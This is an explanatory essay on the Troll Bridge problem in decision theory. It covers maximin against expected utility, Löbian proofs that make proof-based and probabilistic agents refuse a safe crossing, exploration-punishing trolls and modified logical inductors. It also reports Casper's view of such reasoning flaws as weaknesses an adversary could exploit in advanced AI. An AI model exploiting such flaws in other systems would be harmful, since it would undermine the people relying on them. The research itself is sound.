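Over N rounds, the agent's expected utility is 10N(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive when p is below N/(N + 1). For ten rounds the limit is 10/11, compared with 1/2 for a single crossing. An agent with p = 0.6 should refuse a single crossing, which has an expected utility of −2, but should start a series of ten, which has an expected utility of 34. The first crossing is partly an experiment, and if it succeeds, the agent gains 10 from each of the nine remaining crossings. The commenter who proposed crossing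 for its expected utility made the related point that an agent that survived would have outside confirmation of its own consistency.

In the second version, the trigger is drawn again in each round. An agent that always crosses expects 8 per round, or 80 in all. It learns nothing from a safe crossing about the next one, so the limit on p remains 1/2 however long the series is. The worst case is ten explosions in a row, for a total of −100.

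| | Expected utility | Worst case | Pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | |
| Trigger revealed by first crossing: cross, and continue if safe | 89 | −10 | 10/11 |
| Trigger drawn afresh: always cross | 80 | −100 | 1/2 |

The difference of 9 between the two crossing policies is the value of what the agent learns from the first crossing. Without that knowledge, the agent would face a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 in each of the nine remaining rounds.

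Demski's trigger □⊥ fits the first version, because PA can't be consistent in one round and inconsistent in the next. If the trigger is drawn afresh each round, it has to be something that can change, such as the skill of a chess player who has good and bad days.

Maximin selects "never cross" in both versions, since 0 is higher than the worst case for crossing, which is −10 in the first version and −100 in the second. The −100 has a probability of only one in ten billion, although the chance of at least one explosion in ten fresh draws is about 65 per cent. In the first version, lengthening the series to a thousand rounds raises the expected utility of the crossing policy to 8,999, but maximin still rejects it because its worst case remains −10. Minimax regret, which was tied for a single crossing, favours the crossing policy even at ten rounds, because that policy's largest regret is 10,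 while an agent that never crosses may miss a gain of 100.

If an explosion ended the series, the value of always crossing in the second version would fall to about 52, because the agent might lose the later rounds. The first version would still be worth 89, since the agent stops after an explosion anyway.

### Harsanyi's criticism of maximin

Economists and philosophers had argued about the same two rules long before the Troll Bridge problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which institutions people would agree on if they did not know their place in society. He argued that they would use maximin, judging each arrangement by how its worst-off member fares. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should maximise expected utility.

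In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) attacked maximin with an everyday choice. A New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much she would prefer the better job. Harsanyi added that a person who took the rule seriously could never drive over a bridge, because it might collapse, and could never cross a street or marry.

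He argued that maximin violates a continuity requirement by making behaviour depend wholly on unlikely misfortunes, however small their probability. At the troll's bridge, lowering p from 0.4 to one in a million raises the expected utility of crossing from 2 to 9.99998, but a maximin agent ignores the change.

Harsanyi granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but held that this happens only when its choice has an expected utility equal or close to that of the best option. With L = 10, an agent that refuses to cross gives up no expected utility if p is 1/2 or more, and only 0.2 if p is 0.49. But at p = 0.01 it gives up 9.8, nearly the whole value of a safe crossing.

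Rawls did not recommend maximin for every choice. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* reports one of his conditions for using it, that the chooser has hardly any interest in gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. The Troll Bridge problem fails this condition by design, because a safe crossing is worth 10 more than staying and the agent cares as much about that possible gain as about the possible loss. An agent that cared very little about crossing would assign a safe crossing a utility close to 0, and expected utility would then also favour staying unless p was very small.

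Rawls also objected to probabilities that have no basis in empirical evidence, although he would accept indirect evidence. His position is therefore harder to dismiss with examples about planes and streets, because accident records supply probabilities for those. His objection also clearly applies to assigning a probability to the consistency of arithmetic.

### Where p comes from

Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. He offered a choice between two free bets that each pay $100, one if a certain candidate wins an election and the other if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish. Someone who takes the first bet implicitly assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the candidate winning, and someone who takes the second assigns at most 1/2.

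The same test works for PA. A mathematician offered a choice between $100 if PA is consistent and $100 if it is not would almost certainly take the first bet. By Harsanyi's reasoning, her p is then at most 1/2, so crossing the original bridge is worth at least 0 to her, and she doesn't need a more exact figure to conclude this.

He concluded that following maximin amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. This can overstate what a single choice implies. Refusing to cross the original bridge requires a p of only 1/2, and refusing when the loss is 990 requires only 1/100. But an agent that refuses for *every* loss above 0 behaves like an expected-utility maximiser only if p is 1.

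Even that description fails if the agent also meets the second troll, which blows up its bridge if PA is consistent. With a loss of 0.000001, a maximin agent refuses both bridges. No single p can justify both refusals by expected utility, because the agent would have to be nearly certain that PA is inconsistent to refuse the first bridge and nearly certain that PA is consistent to refuse the second. Harsanyi would call this irrational, since he relied on theorems showing that anyone who satisfies a few postulates of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. A defender of maximin can answer that the agent has no hidden belief about PA and refuses both bridges out of caution because it lacks evidence.

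Hill describes a well-known case where many people choose similarly. One urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people tend to prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No probability for the unknown urn can explain both preferences, because black and white would each have to be less likely than 1/2. A strict follower of expected utility must call these people irrational, and Hill notes that some find this drastic. Nothing these people know about the second urn justifies assigning one particular probability to drawing black.

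This supports a defender who refuses to name a value for p, but it doesn't support maximin's degree of caution. Hill also reports the objection that someone who considers only the worst possible contents of the unknown urn would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred than from the unknown one. That person would pass up a bet that may well be far better.

If p is defined only as a summary of what the agent does at bridges, it also cannot be the agent's reason for crossing one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some theorists hold that betting behaviour determines a person's probabilities, while others treat degrees of belief as basic. The agent can use p as a reason if it gets p from another source, such as the $100 bet or its confidence in PA's long record.

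The defender of maximin objects more specifically that an agent estimating p has to use the logic whose soundness is in doubt, whereas a traveller estimating the risk of a plane crash can trust her arithmetic. If PA is inconsistent, it proves both that p is one in a thousand and that p is 999 in a thousand. The estimate is therefore reliable only if PA is consistent, in which case the danger it is meant to measure is absent.

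The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to maximin's guarantee. The agent learns that staying yields at least 0 by reasoning about the troll's program, and if PA is inconsistent, PA also proves that staying yields −10. An agent that can't trust its logic enough to estimate a risk has no better reason to trust it to prove a bound. The agent has to act on reasoning it can't fully certify, whichever rule it follows.

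A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested getting p from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by running a market of traders. According to the comment, a logical inductor that learns from PA's proofs gives "PA is consistent" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and whether crossing is worthwhile depends on the version of the algorithm and on how much the agent wants to cross. Two well-designed versions could give different values of p.

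How much that matters depends on the stakes, because the agent only needs to know whether p is above or below 10/(10 + L). When the loss is a millionth, it crosses on almost any estimate. At the original stakes, it crosses if it thinks PA is more likely consistent than not. When the loss is 9,999,990, it has to distinguish a probability of one in two million from one in 500,000, and neither PA's record nor a $100 bet is precise enough to do that.

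## Why some expected-utility maximisers also refuse to cross

The formula 10 − 20p uses the same probability for the trigger whether the agent crosses or stays. That would be right if the danger were a rotten plank, since the agent's choice has no bearing on whether a plank is rotten. But an agent that values its actions by conditional expectation has to use the probability of the trigger *given that it crosses*, which may be far higher than p. *Troll Bridge* describes an expected-utility maximiser for which this conditional probability is 1, even though the agent may think its logic is almost certainly consistent. The argument began with the proof-based agent, where the steps are easier to follow.

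### The proof for the proof-based agent

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The aim is to prove □X → X, because Löb's theorem then gives X. PA can carry out each of these steps.

1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Only two lines of the agent's program return "cross". So PA must prove either "if the agent crosses, it gets +10" or "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".
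4. An agent that crosses cannot get two different utilities. Since PA also proves X, it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA therefore proves a contradiction, so □⊥ is true.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is X, and it now depends only on the supposition that PA proves X.
8. Hence □X → X holds with no suppositions left, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

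PA also proves that staying yields 0. If PA is consistent, it proves nothing better about crossing, so the agent stays.

Demski's post goes too quickly at step 5. It derives the inconsistency "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10", but two conditionals with the same "if" part and incompatible "then" parts don't contradict each other. They only imply that the "if" part is false. A reader who had got stuck here worked out the missing steps in the comments:

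```
□(¬cross)
□(cross → U = +10)
□□(cross → U = +10)
□(cross)
□⊥
```

The second line follows from the first because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, which gives the third line. Because of the chicken rule built into the agent's program, PA can verify that the program returns "cross" if this particular sentence is provable. So PA proves that the agent crosses, having already proved that it doesn't.

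Another commenter found a gap in the order of the argument. Demski's version supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. This is not valid in general, because PA can prove "A implies (□B → B)" without proving that A implies B. The commenter's counterexample takes A to be □B → B. Then "A implies (□B → B)" is trivially true, and the disputed step would give (□B → B) → B for every sentence B. If B is ⊥, this is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

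The objection is correct, but the order of steps above avoids it. "If the agent crosses" is part of X, and the derivation applies Löb's theorem only at the end, when no supposition is open. The rest of the derivation doesn't change.

### The same proof with probabilities

Demski's second agent assigns probabilities to sentences, and he assumes that it gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA can refute. It decides as follows.

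```
def A():
    if   P(cross) = 0:                return "cross"
    elif P(stay) = 0:                 return "stay"
    elif E[U | cross] > E[U | stay]:  return "cross"
    else:                             return "stay"
```

The first two conditions are the probabilistic chicken rule. The agent then maximises expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. Unlike the proof-based agent, it can cross because the odds are good, without a proof that crossing is safe.

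The troll also changes, and now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because P(cross) was 0. This is a dumb reason by most standards, since the agent crosses only because it was certain that it wouldn't.

Let X again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. PA then refutes "the agent crosses and gets +10", so the agent gives that sentence probability 0. If P(cross) is above 0, all of it must belong to the case in which the agent crosses and gets −10:

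E[U | cross] = (10 × 0 − 10 × P(cross)) / P(cross) = −10.

Let X be the statement that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. Suppose PA proves X. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would not cross to maximise expected utility. If it does cross, it must be because P(cross) was 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves X, X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is therefore −10, and it stays.

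Suppose that before it learns of the proof, a confident agent gives a probability of 0.5 to staying, 0.495 to crossing safely and 0.005 to crossing and causing an explosion. Its conditional expectation for crossing is 9.8. The proof then rules out a safe crossing. If the agent rescales the two remaining probabilities to add up to 1, staying gets about 0.99 and an explosion about 0.01. The agent still thinks an explosion very unlikely, but only because it thinks crossing very unlikely. An explosion is now certain given that it crosses, so its conditional expectation for crossing falls to the value of an explosion. The same would happen if it had started with a probability of one in a billion for the explosion.

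The size of the loss makes no difference either. If the explosion has a utility of −0.000001, the conditional expectation of crossing is −0.000001, which is still below 0, so the agent turns down a crossing that would have been worth +10. The proof works even when the explosion has a utility of 0, because this agent stays when there is a tie. (Demski notes that if the agent crossed in a tie instead, the troll could be made to punish ties as well, and the proof would work again.) If the explosion left the agent slightly better off than staying, say with a utility of +1, the proof would fail, because the agent would have a good reason to cross even if it expected the explosion.

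So, as under maximin, the refusal depends on how the outcomes rank and not on how much better or worse one is than another. Someone who saw only its choices at this bridge could easily mistake the agent for an extremely cautious one.

Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), objecting that the agent refuses to cross regardless of its prior. He would call the refusal reasonable if the proof applied only to agents that thought PA likely to be inconsistent.

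### Whether worst-case reasoning is to blame

The commenter who blamed the agent's excessive caution thought that using probabilities would fix the problem. Demski replied that "uncertainty doesn't really save us", and that the agent can refuse to cross even when an explosion is only slightly worse than staying.

One way to settle this is to make the agent less cautious and check whether its decision changes. PA proves X, so X is true in every model of PA, and the probabilistic agent gets −10 in every model in which it crosses. Such models exist if PA is consistent, because in a model where □⊥ is true, PA refutes every sentence, P(cross) is 0 and the agent crosses.

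The table compares three ways to value crossing. In the middle column, the agent's choice gives no evidence about the trigger, as in the calculation with an independent p. The right-hand column uses only the models in which the agent crosses.

| How the agent values crossing | Choice is no evidence | Models in which it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| By the worst case | −10 | −10 |
| By the average, with p = 0.01 in the middle column | 9.8 | −10 |
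| By the best case | +10 | −10 |

Staying is worth 0 in every column. In the middle column, a less cautious rule changes the choice from staying to crossing. In the right-hand column, the best and worst outcomes of crossing are both −10, so Hurwicz's weighted average is −10 whatever the weight λ, and even the most optimistic rule chooses to stay.

Demski is therefore right about the probabilistic agent. It refuses to cross because it uses conditional expectation, and so considers only the cases in which it crosses. The charge of caution better fits the proof-based agent, which crosses only with a guarantee.

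The commenter also proposed a remedy, which is to calculate expected utility with the agent's actual probabilities instead of those it would have in the imagined world where it crosses. This holds p fixed, so the calculation would again favour crossing. But the agent would no longer value crossing by its conditional expectation, so it would be following a different decision theory. The commenter had not worked out what such an agent should believe about impossible worlds.

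Demski was more inclined to say that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that no account of counterfactuals should have to handle it, than to say that the agent reasons well or that ordinary uncertainty would fix its reasoning.

### Crossing as evidence about oneself

The central idea of evidential decision theory is to value actions by conditional expectation. Causal decision theory instead uses a counterfactual expectation, the utility the agent expects the action to bring about. The two expectations differ when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

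The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but some people have a lesion that both inclines them to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so a simple evidential agent that would enjoy smoking refuses to smoke. Most people find this silly, because refusing doesn't remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion. It makes the agent cross and makes the troll blow up the bridge, so the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of inconsistency. Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", partly because he was never satisfied with how the original is set up.

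The proof-based agent doesn't use probabilities, but Demski classes it with the evidential agents. It adds "the agent crosses" to what it knows and looks for what follows, as if it had observed itself crossing.

Eisenstat gave a similar diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The proof starts from the agent's action and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded. But the search causes the action, so the inference runs from effect to cause. Eisenstat wrote that the inference is valid but isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. A standard way to block such inferences in causal models is to cut the links between an action and its causes, so that supposing the action changes only what comes after it. Eisenstat took his example to show that nobody yet had a good equivalent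 for logical facts.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued, and Demski agreed, that the right inference depends on who is reasoning. Someone who knows the agent's program and sees the agent start across the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent itself should not make this inference when deciding whether to cross, because it should then consider only what its crossing would cause.

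Demski also complained that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. Gurkenglas doubted this and gave the example of a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. Gurkenglas asked whether this man chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski replied that he was objecting to the agent choosing as if it believed it had such control, and that an evidential agent need not have any opinion about control.

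Another commenter defended the idea that the agent can control whether PA is consistent. The commenter argued that PA would be inconsistent if a ball both stopped and kept rolling, so in that sense PA's consistency depends on the ball. Demski thought this confused a contradiction in the world with a proof of one. PA proves that nothing both happens and doesn't happen, so an agent that reasons in PA is certain that no ball will do this, but it can't rule out that a proof of a contradiction exists. The commenter answered that someone with no logic beyond PA could hardly tell an inconsistent PA from an inconsistent world. That seems right if PA is inconsistent, but it gives an agent with a consistent logic little reason to think that crossing would change anything.

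In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. He concludes that the two expectations ought to be equal, but admits that evidential agents "are doing silly things" at the bridge. He believes that evidential decision theory can be defended against most objections like the smoking lesion, but not against Troll Bridge.

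### A sane inference or a circular one

Gurkenglas thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. Demski suspected that it was circular, and that crossing looks bad only because the agent can prove that it looks bad. They discussed chess to try to find out who was right.

Demski gave the example of a chess player who avoids a winning queen sacrifice because she thinks only poor players make such moves. Gurkenglas was not convinced that this is a mistake. If she has evidence but no proof that the sacrifice wins, she may sensibly rely on the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail. If she can prove that they fail, there is nothing to object to. Gurkenglas asked for a chess-like game in which this kind of reasoning would make a proof-based player do worse.

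Demski accepted the rule of thumb but objected to treating a move as new evidence of bad play while supposing the move in order to evaluate it. For a game, he suggested an opponent who can read the player's source code, and who defeats a certain strategy if the player chose it for a dumb reason and otherwise lets it succeed. He guessed that this wasn't what Gurkenglas wanted. The game is a chess version of Troll Bridge, so anyone who thinks the agent is sane in the original problem will think it is sane in this one too.

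Demski conceded that a player may reasonably expect further bad moves after a bad-looking one. He added that if this is as similar to the reasoning at the bridge as he had been suggesting, then that reasoning makes sense too. But he still held that a player reasons badly if a move looks bad to her *only* because she expects to play badly after it.

That left the question of which case the bridge resembles. He could see the proof-based agent's inability to prove safety as an independent reason not to cross. He found no such reason for the probabilistic agent, which can cross as a calculated risk. He argued that even if this agent thought crossing was probably dumb, it shouldn't be 100 per cent certain, so some payoffs that rank the outcomes in the same order should make the risk worth taking.

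Eisenstat's original proof is relevant to the charge of circularity because it doesn't assume that crossing is provably bad. It uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of Löb's theorem. He gave it for an agent that acts on proofs, but the method also works for the probabilistic agent. Let S be the sentence "the agent crosses and gets +10", and add S to PA as an extra axiom.

1. In the enlarged theory, the agent crosses and the bridge survives. So the agent did not cross because P(cross) was 0, and must have crossed for its expected utility.
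2. If S had probability 0, the conditional expectation of crossing would be −10 and the agent would have stayed. So S has a probability above 0.
3. The agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes. So PA does not refute S.
4. If PA does not refute S, PA together with S is consistent. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. So PA together with S is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes S.

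On this route, the agent can cross safely only if it thinks a safe crossing is possible, which requires that PA not refute one. PA can prove this requirement, and it therefore refutes a safe crossing, so the agent's conclusion doesn't come from a prior suspicion of crossing.

This makes the inference seem more reasonable, but it doesn't answer Demski's complaint. Löb's theorem for X is in effect Gödel's theorem for PA with the denial of X added, so the two proofs rest on the same fact. PA can refute a safe crossing only because the agent would act on the refutation. If the agent's choice didn't depend on what PA refutes, step 3 and therefore the whole proof would fail.

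Both verdicts can therefore be right, because they concern different uses of the conclusion. The conclusion is sound as a prediction about this agent, and an observer with the source code should accept it. But it is a poor reason for the agent to stay, since it is provable partly because the agent is ready to act on it. Committed evidential reasoners disagree with Demski here. They think an agent should decide by the same inferences an observer would draw, so they see nothing wrong with staying for this reason.

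### Agents that cannot see every proof

The probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes, which no real reasoner can do. Several commenters hoped that a more limited agent would cross. One of them pointed out that an agent with ordinary uncertainty about mathematics doesn't need a proof before it crosses. A rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99 per cent chance of +10 would be enough.

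Demski replied that once such an agent finds the proof that crossing leads to −10, it becomes certain of that conclusion. In his view, the argument needs only an agent that accepts any proof it finds and eventually finds this one.

A later commenter pressed him on what □ means in that case. If □X means that PA proves X, the step from □X to X fails, because a limited agent might not have found the proof and could cross for its expected utility even though X is provable. If □X means that the agent's own search finds a proof of X, the step works, but the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply, because a limited search finds only finitely many of PA's theorems.

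Demski chose the second reading and pointed the commenter to Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which shows roughly that Löb's result still holds for proofs up to a given length if the limit is large enough. Demski admitted that applying the theorem here needs further assumptions, because a limited search isn't generally guaranteed to find the right proof about itself. The commenter had found it odd that a limited agent might be safe where an all-knowing one is not. This may well be true of an agent with a very short search, because it would not find the proof.

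A longer proof search gives the agent less protection from the argument against action 1. In the bounded version of Eisenstat's example, the agent looks only at proofs up to length n, and the length of the proof that action 1 pays badly grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. Multiplying n by a thousand therefore adds only a roughly fixed amount to the length of that proof. To decide before it finds this proof, the agent has to stop very early, when most of its other beliefs are still unreliable.

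Demski argues that the troll should also punish a learning agent for crossing at random, since that too is a dumb reason to cross. If it does, the agent can't use occasional random crossings to build up a record of the bridge holding. He regards random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule. That rule covers actions with probability 0, but it can be widened to cover any action with a probability below some small number ε, and an agent that explores takes each action with a small probability supplied by a random device.

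For an exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The proof then only has to consider a single round. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing in this round yields −10, and suppose it crosses. It knows that staying is better, so it must either be exploring or have assigned probability 0 to crossing, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. In both cases the bridge blows up, so if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10.

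*Troll Bridge* extends the claim to a logical inductor that explores and faces the bridge repeatedly. According to Demski, the agent may cross for a long time, collecting +10 each time and seeming to learn that the bridge is safe, until "one day, it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing the bridge!" If he is right, a theorem about itself can make the agent stop crossing, however many times it has crossed safely. But he omits the proof, saying only that this case is more complicated than the others.

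*passing troll bridge* supports this claim only in part. Crossing safely has utility 1, an explosion 0 and not trying 0.5, which is the usual problem on another scale, and the troll punishes only exploratory crossings. The post first calls the argument for refusal "rather sketchy", then considers different versions of the inductor. In a version where probabilities jump to 100 per cent as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably does end up refusing.

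The standard inductor has no such jump, but the post describes a loophole with a similar effect. An inductor's probabilities are prices in a market where traders bet on sentences, and a budget limits how much each trader can lose. Once a proof of a sentence appears, betting on that sentence carries no risk, so the budget no longer limits the size of the bet. A small trader can then bet enough to outweigh even a rich trader who has been betting that crossing is good. The market accepts the proved sentence and the agent acts on it, which supplies the link from "provable" to "true" that Löb's theorem needs. The post concludes that this "appears to allow" a standard inductor to end up refusing to cross, but does not prove that it must. Limiting the size of bets closes the loophole, and the agent then seems able to keep crossing.

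By contrast, an agent that learns without reasoning about proofs crosses if it starts with a high enough opinion of crossing, gets its reward and keeps crossing. If it starts with a low opinion, it tries the bridge only when exploring, gets punished every time and never learns that the bridge can be safe. Demski considers this unfortunate but not irrational, because the outcome depends on where the agent starts, and anyone would avoid a fire that had burned them every time.

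More recent work leaves the question open for limited reasoners. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would choose to leave its own future decisions unmodified. It repeats Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski's proof for the probabilistic bridge still holds, because it applies the theorem to provability in PA and requires only that the probabilities respect what PA refutes. Armstrong's observation would help an agent that trusted its conclusions to a high degree without treating any proof as final.

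Demski and colleagues also call it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks. By that standard the probabilistic troll is unfair, since it responds differently to two agents that both cross, depending on why they crossed. The original troll is harder to dismiss as unfair, because it treats every agent that crosses alike and reacts only to whether PA is consistent. Their results don't yet cover agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs, for which they offer conjectures based on a modified form of logical induction that Eisenstat proposed.

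## Which trolls allow a safe crossing, and which agents manage it

An agent that refuses to cross the bridge gives up 10 utility each time crossing would have been safe, and nothing if no agent can cross safely. How much it gives up therefore depends on the troll's trigger, and □⊥ is one of several proposed triggers.

### Five triggers

The simplest troll blows up the bridge at every crossing. With the usual payoffs, crossing always yields −10, so any agent that knows the troll's rule should stay.

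The original trigger in *Troll Bridge*, □⊥, allows a safe crossing if PA is consistent. Even a program whose only instruction is "cross" then gets +10.

Another troll punishes exploration (trying an action in order to learn about it). An agent that crosses because it already expects to gain is safe. If a fraction e of an agent's crossings are exploratory, its average payoff per crossing is 10 − 20e, which is positive when e is below 1/2.

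Suppose an agent explores in 2 per cent of rounds, choosing at random between crossing and staying. If it crosses in all the other rounds, only one in 99 of its crossings is exploratory, and crossings yield about 9.8 on average. If it stays in all the other rounds, every crossing is exploratory and yields −10. Both habits are stable because the agent's past results favour what it already does.

Maximin can favour crossing this troll's bridge. An agent with no exploration step in its program can rule out the trigger, so its worst-case bound for crossing is +10. An agent that can't tell whether it is exploring has a bound of −10, so it doesn't cross.

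A stricter troll also punishes any agent that crosses without a record of safe crossings. An agent has no such record before its first crossing, so no agent can ever start one.

The last troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves X, the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". If PA proves X, this rule makes X true. PA can verify this from the rule alone, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The bridge therefore blows up under every agent that crosses, however it makes decisions. This is the reverse of the friendlier bridge, which is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe.

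| The troll punishes | Who can cross safely | Maximin | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crossing | Nobody | Stay | Stay |
| Crossing when PA is inconsistent | Anyone, if PA is consistent | Stay | Cross if p is below 1/2; stay if the agent uses conditional expectation and accepts the Löbian proof |
| Exploratory crossing | Agents that cross because they expect to gain | Cross if the agent can rule out that it is exploring; otherwise stay | Cross if fewer than half of its crossings would be exploratory |
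| Crossing without a record of safe crossings | Nobody | Stay | Stay |
| Crossing when PA proves that crossing yields −10 | Nobody | Stay | Stay |

When no agent can cross safely, maximin and expected utility maximization lead to the same choice, so an agent loses nothing by using maximin. Maximin does worse only with the □⊥ troll, and with the exploration troll when the agent is unsure of its own motives.

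*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes another troll, which blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has positive expected utility. A safe crossing has a utility of 1, and the agent refuses to cross even when the explosion has a utility of −0.0001 and a prior probability of 0.0001. If that probability stayed fixed, crossing would have an expected utility of about 0.9999.

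Whether an agent can cross Casper's bridge depends on which expected value the troll checks. If the troll checks the conditional expectation, a proof of X makes that expectation negative, which sets off the trigger. PA therefore proves □X → X again, and no agent whose probabilities respect proofs can cross safely, whatever its decision rule. If the troll checks a counterfactual expectation that a proof doesn't necessarily change, an agent that expects to gain can cross.

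### Demski's two tests

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes two tests for whether a problem with an unpleasant troll is a "real Troll Bridge". The first is whether the agent refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs. The second is whether the problem can make every agent of the kind being examined fail while still seeming to allow success.

The exploration troll fails the first test, because a learner that starts with a high opinion of crossing carries on crossing.

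A troll that punishes crossings without a record passes the first test, because the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs. But it fails the second, because the agent has no way to cross safely. By contrast, Demski has a strong intuition that with the original troll, "the agent could just cross, and all would be well".

Someone who shares the evidential agent's reasoning may not have this intuition. The second test is less subjective if we send the program that always crosses. That program gets across the original bridge if PA is consistent, but the troll that demands a record blows up the bridge on the program's first attempt.

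### Whether the problem is fair

Learning agents have a good reason to explore, because a wrong belief about an action can last forever if the agent never takes that action. Demski and Garrabrant note that the mistake in five-and-ten is stable in this way, and that further learning or thinking doesn't correct it. One critic of exploration steps concluded that a troll that punishes exploration makes the problem unfair, since exploration is how an agent learns what its actions cause.

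The critic used payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. To show how general the difficulty is, the critic went through standard solutions to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

Some strategies pick a machine at random now and then, and a troll can punish the random picks. Another strategy overestimates machines it hasn't tried and returns to neglected ones at a slowly falling rate. If it starts with a low enough estimate of crossing, a troll that punishes those returns can keep it off the bridge for good. Other strategies increase each machine's expected reward by a bonus for the information a play would provide, so a troll can punish any crossing made when the bonus is large. A person who didn't know the troll's rule might also never learn to cross if the troll punished the thought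 "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

The critic compared exploration to a randomised controlled trial. If good performance depends on being able to run experiments, nobody should demand it in a setting that punishes experiments. (The critic disliked exploration steps for a different reason, which is that an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually try something irreversible and disastrous.)

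The critic knew of one possible exception, Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that a troll can still exploit this randomisation. The critic replied that a Thompson sampler has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect, but granted that a troll could punish crossing whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

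Suppose the sampler gives a 30 per cent chance to "the bridge holds" and 70 per cent to "the bridge blows up". Crossing has an expected utility of 0.3, below the 0.5 for staying, but the sampler still crosses 30 per cent of the time. The modified troll blows up the bridge each time it does, so the sampler becomes even less confident that the bridge will hold. If the chances were reversed, crossing would have the highest expected utility, the bridge would hold, and the sampler would become more confident. So the outcome again depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

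The commenter who doubted Thompson sampling also suggested that an agent could simulate similar but simpler agents and learn from their experiments, so it would rarely have to take the risk itself. The critic answered that the usual design for logical inductors explores infinitely often, so learning from others wouldn't make it explore less.

Another commenter defended the chicken rule, arguing that without it the agent might be unable to reason about actions it won't take. The commenter thought an agent might keep the rule as a foundation for its reasoning and still decide not to apply it at the troll's bridge.

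Demski and the critic largely agree about the exploration troll, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also calls an unfair problem for learners that don't reason logically. They differ over the original troll, which the critic regards as the same problem in another form. A proof-based agent takes a bad-looking action only if PA is inconsistent, so □⊥ is in effect the condition under which it explores.

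That comparison is accurate about when the proof-based agent crosses, but it overlooks a difference in what the agent risks. An exploring learner actually explores, and the troll punishes it for doing so. If PA is consistent, the □⊥ troll never punishes anyone, so an agent that stays off its bridge avoids an explosion that could not have happened. The charge of unfairness is therefore much weaker against the original troll.

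Casper counts the agent's refusal to cross as a weakness, and would do so even if the problem were unfair. He is interested in weaknesses that do no harm in ordinary situations but that an adversary could exploit in an advanced AI system.

### Limiting what traders can bet

One way for an agent to cross the bridge is to use a modified logical inductor that limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell according to its wealth. In a standard logical inductor, small traders can bet without limit on a proved sentence.

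The modified design came from a commenter's question about an inductor in which a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money tries to make the agent cross. The design includes such a trader, called the enforcer. The payoffs are again 1, 0 and 0.5. The enforcer starts buying shares in a safe crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and will spend its whole budget if the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, the market values crossing at 0.505 or more, so the agent crosses rather than stay for 0.5.

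If a proof that crossing is bad now appeared, traders who believed it would bet against crossing, but they could not outspend a rich enough enforcer, so the agent would still cross. The Löbian argument therefore fails here at the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross on the basis of expected utility", and it gives no reason to expect such a proof.

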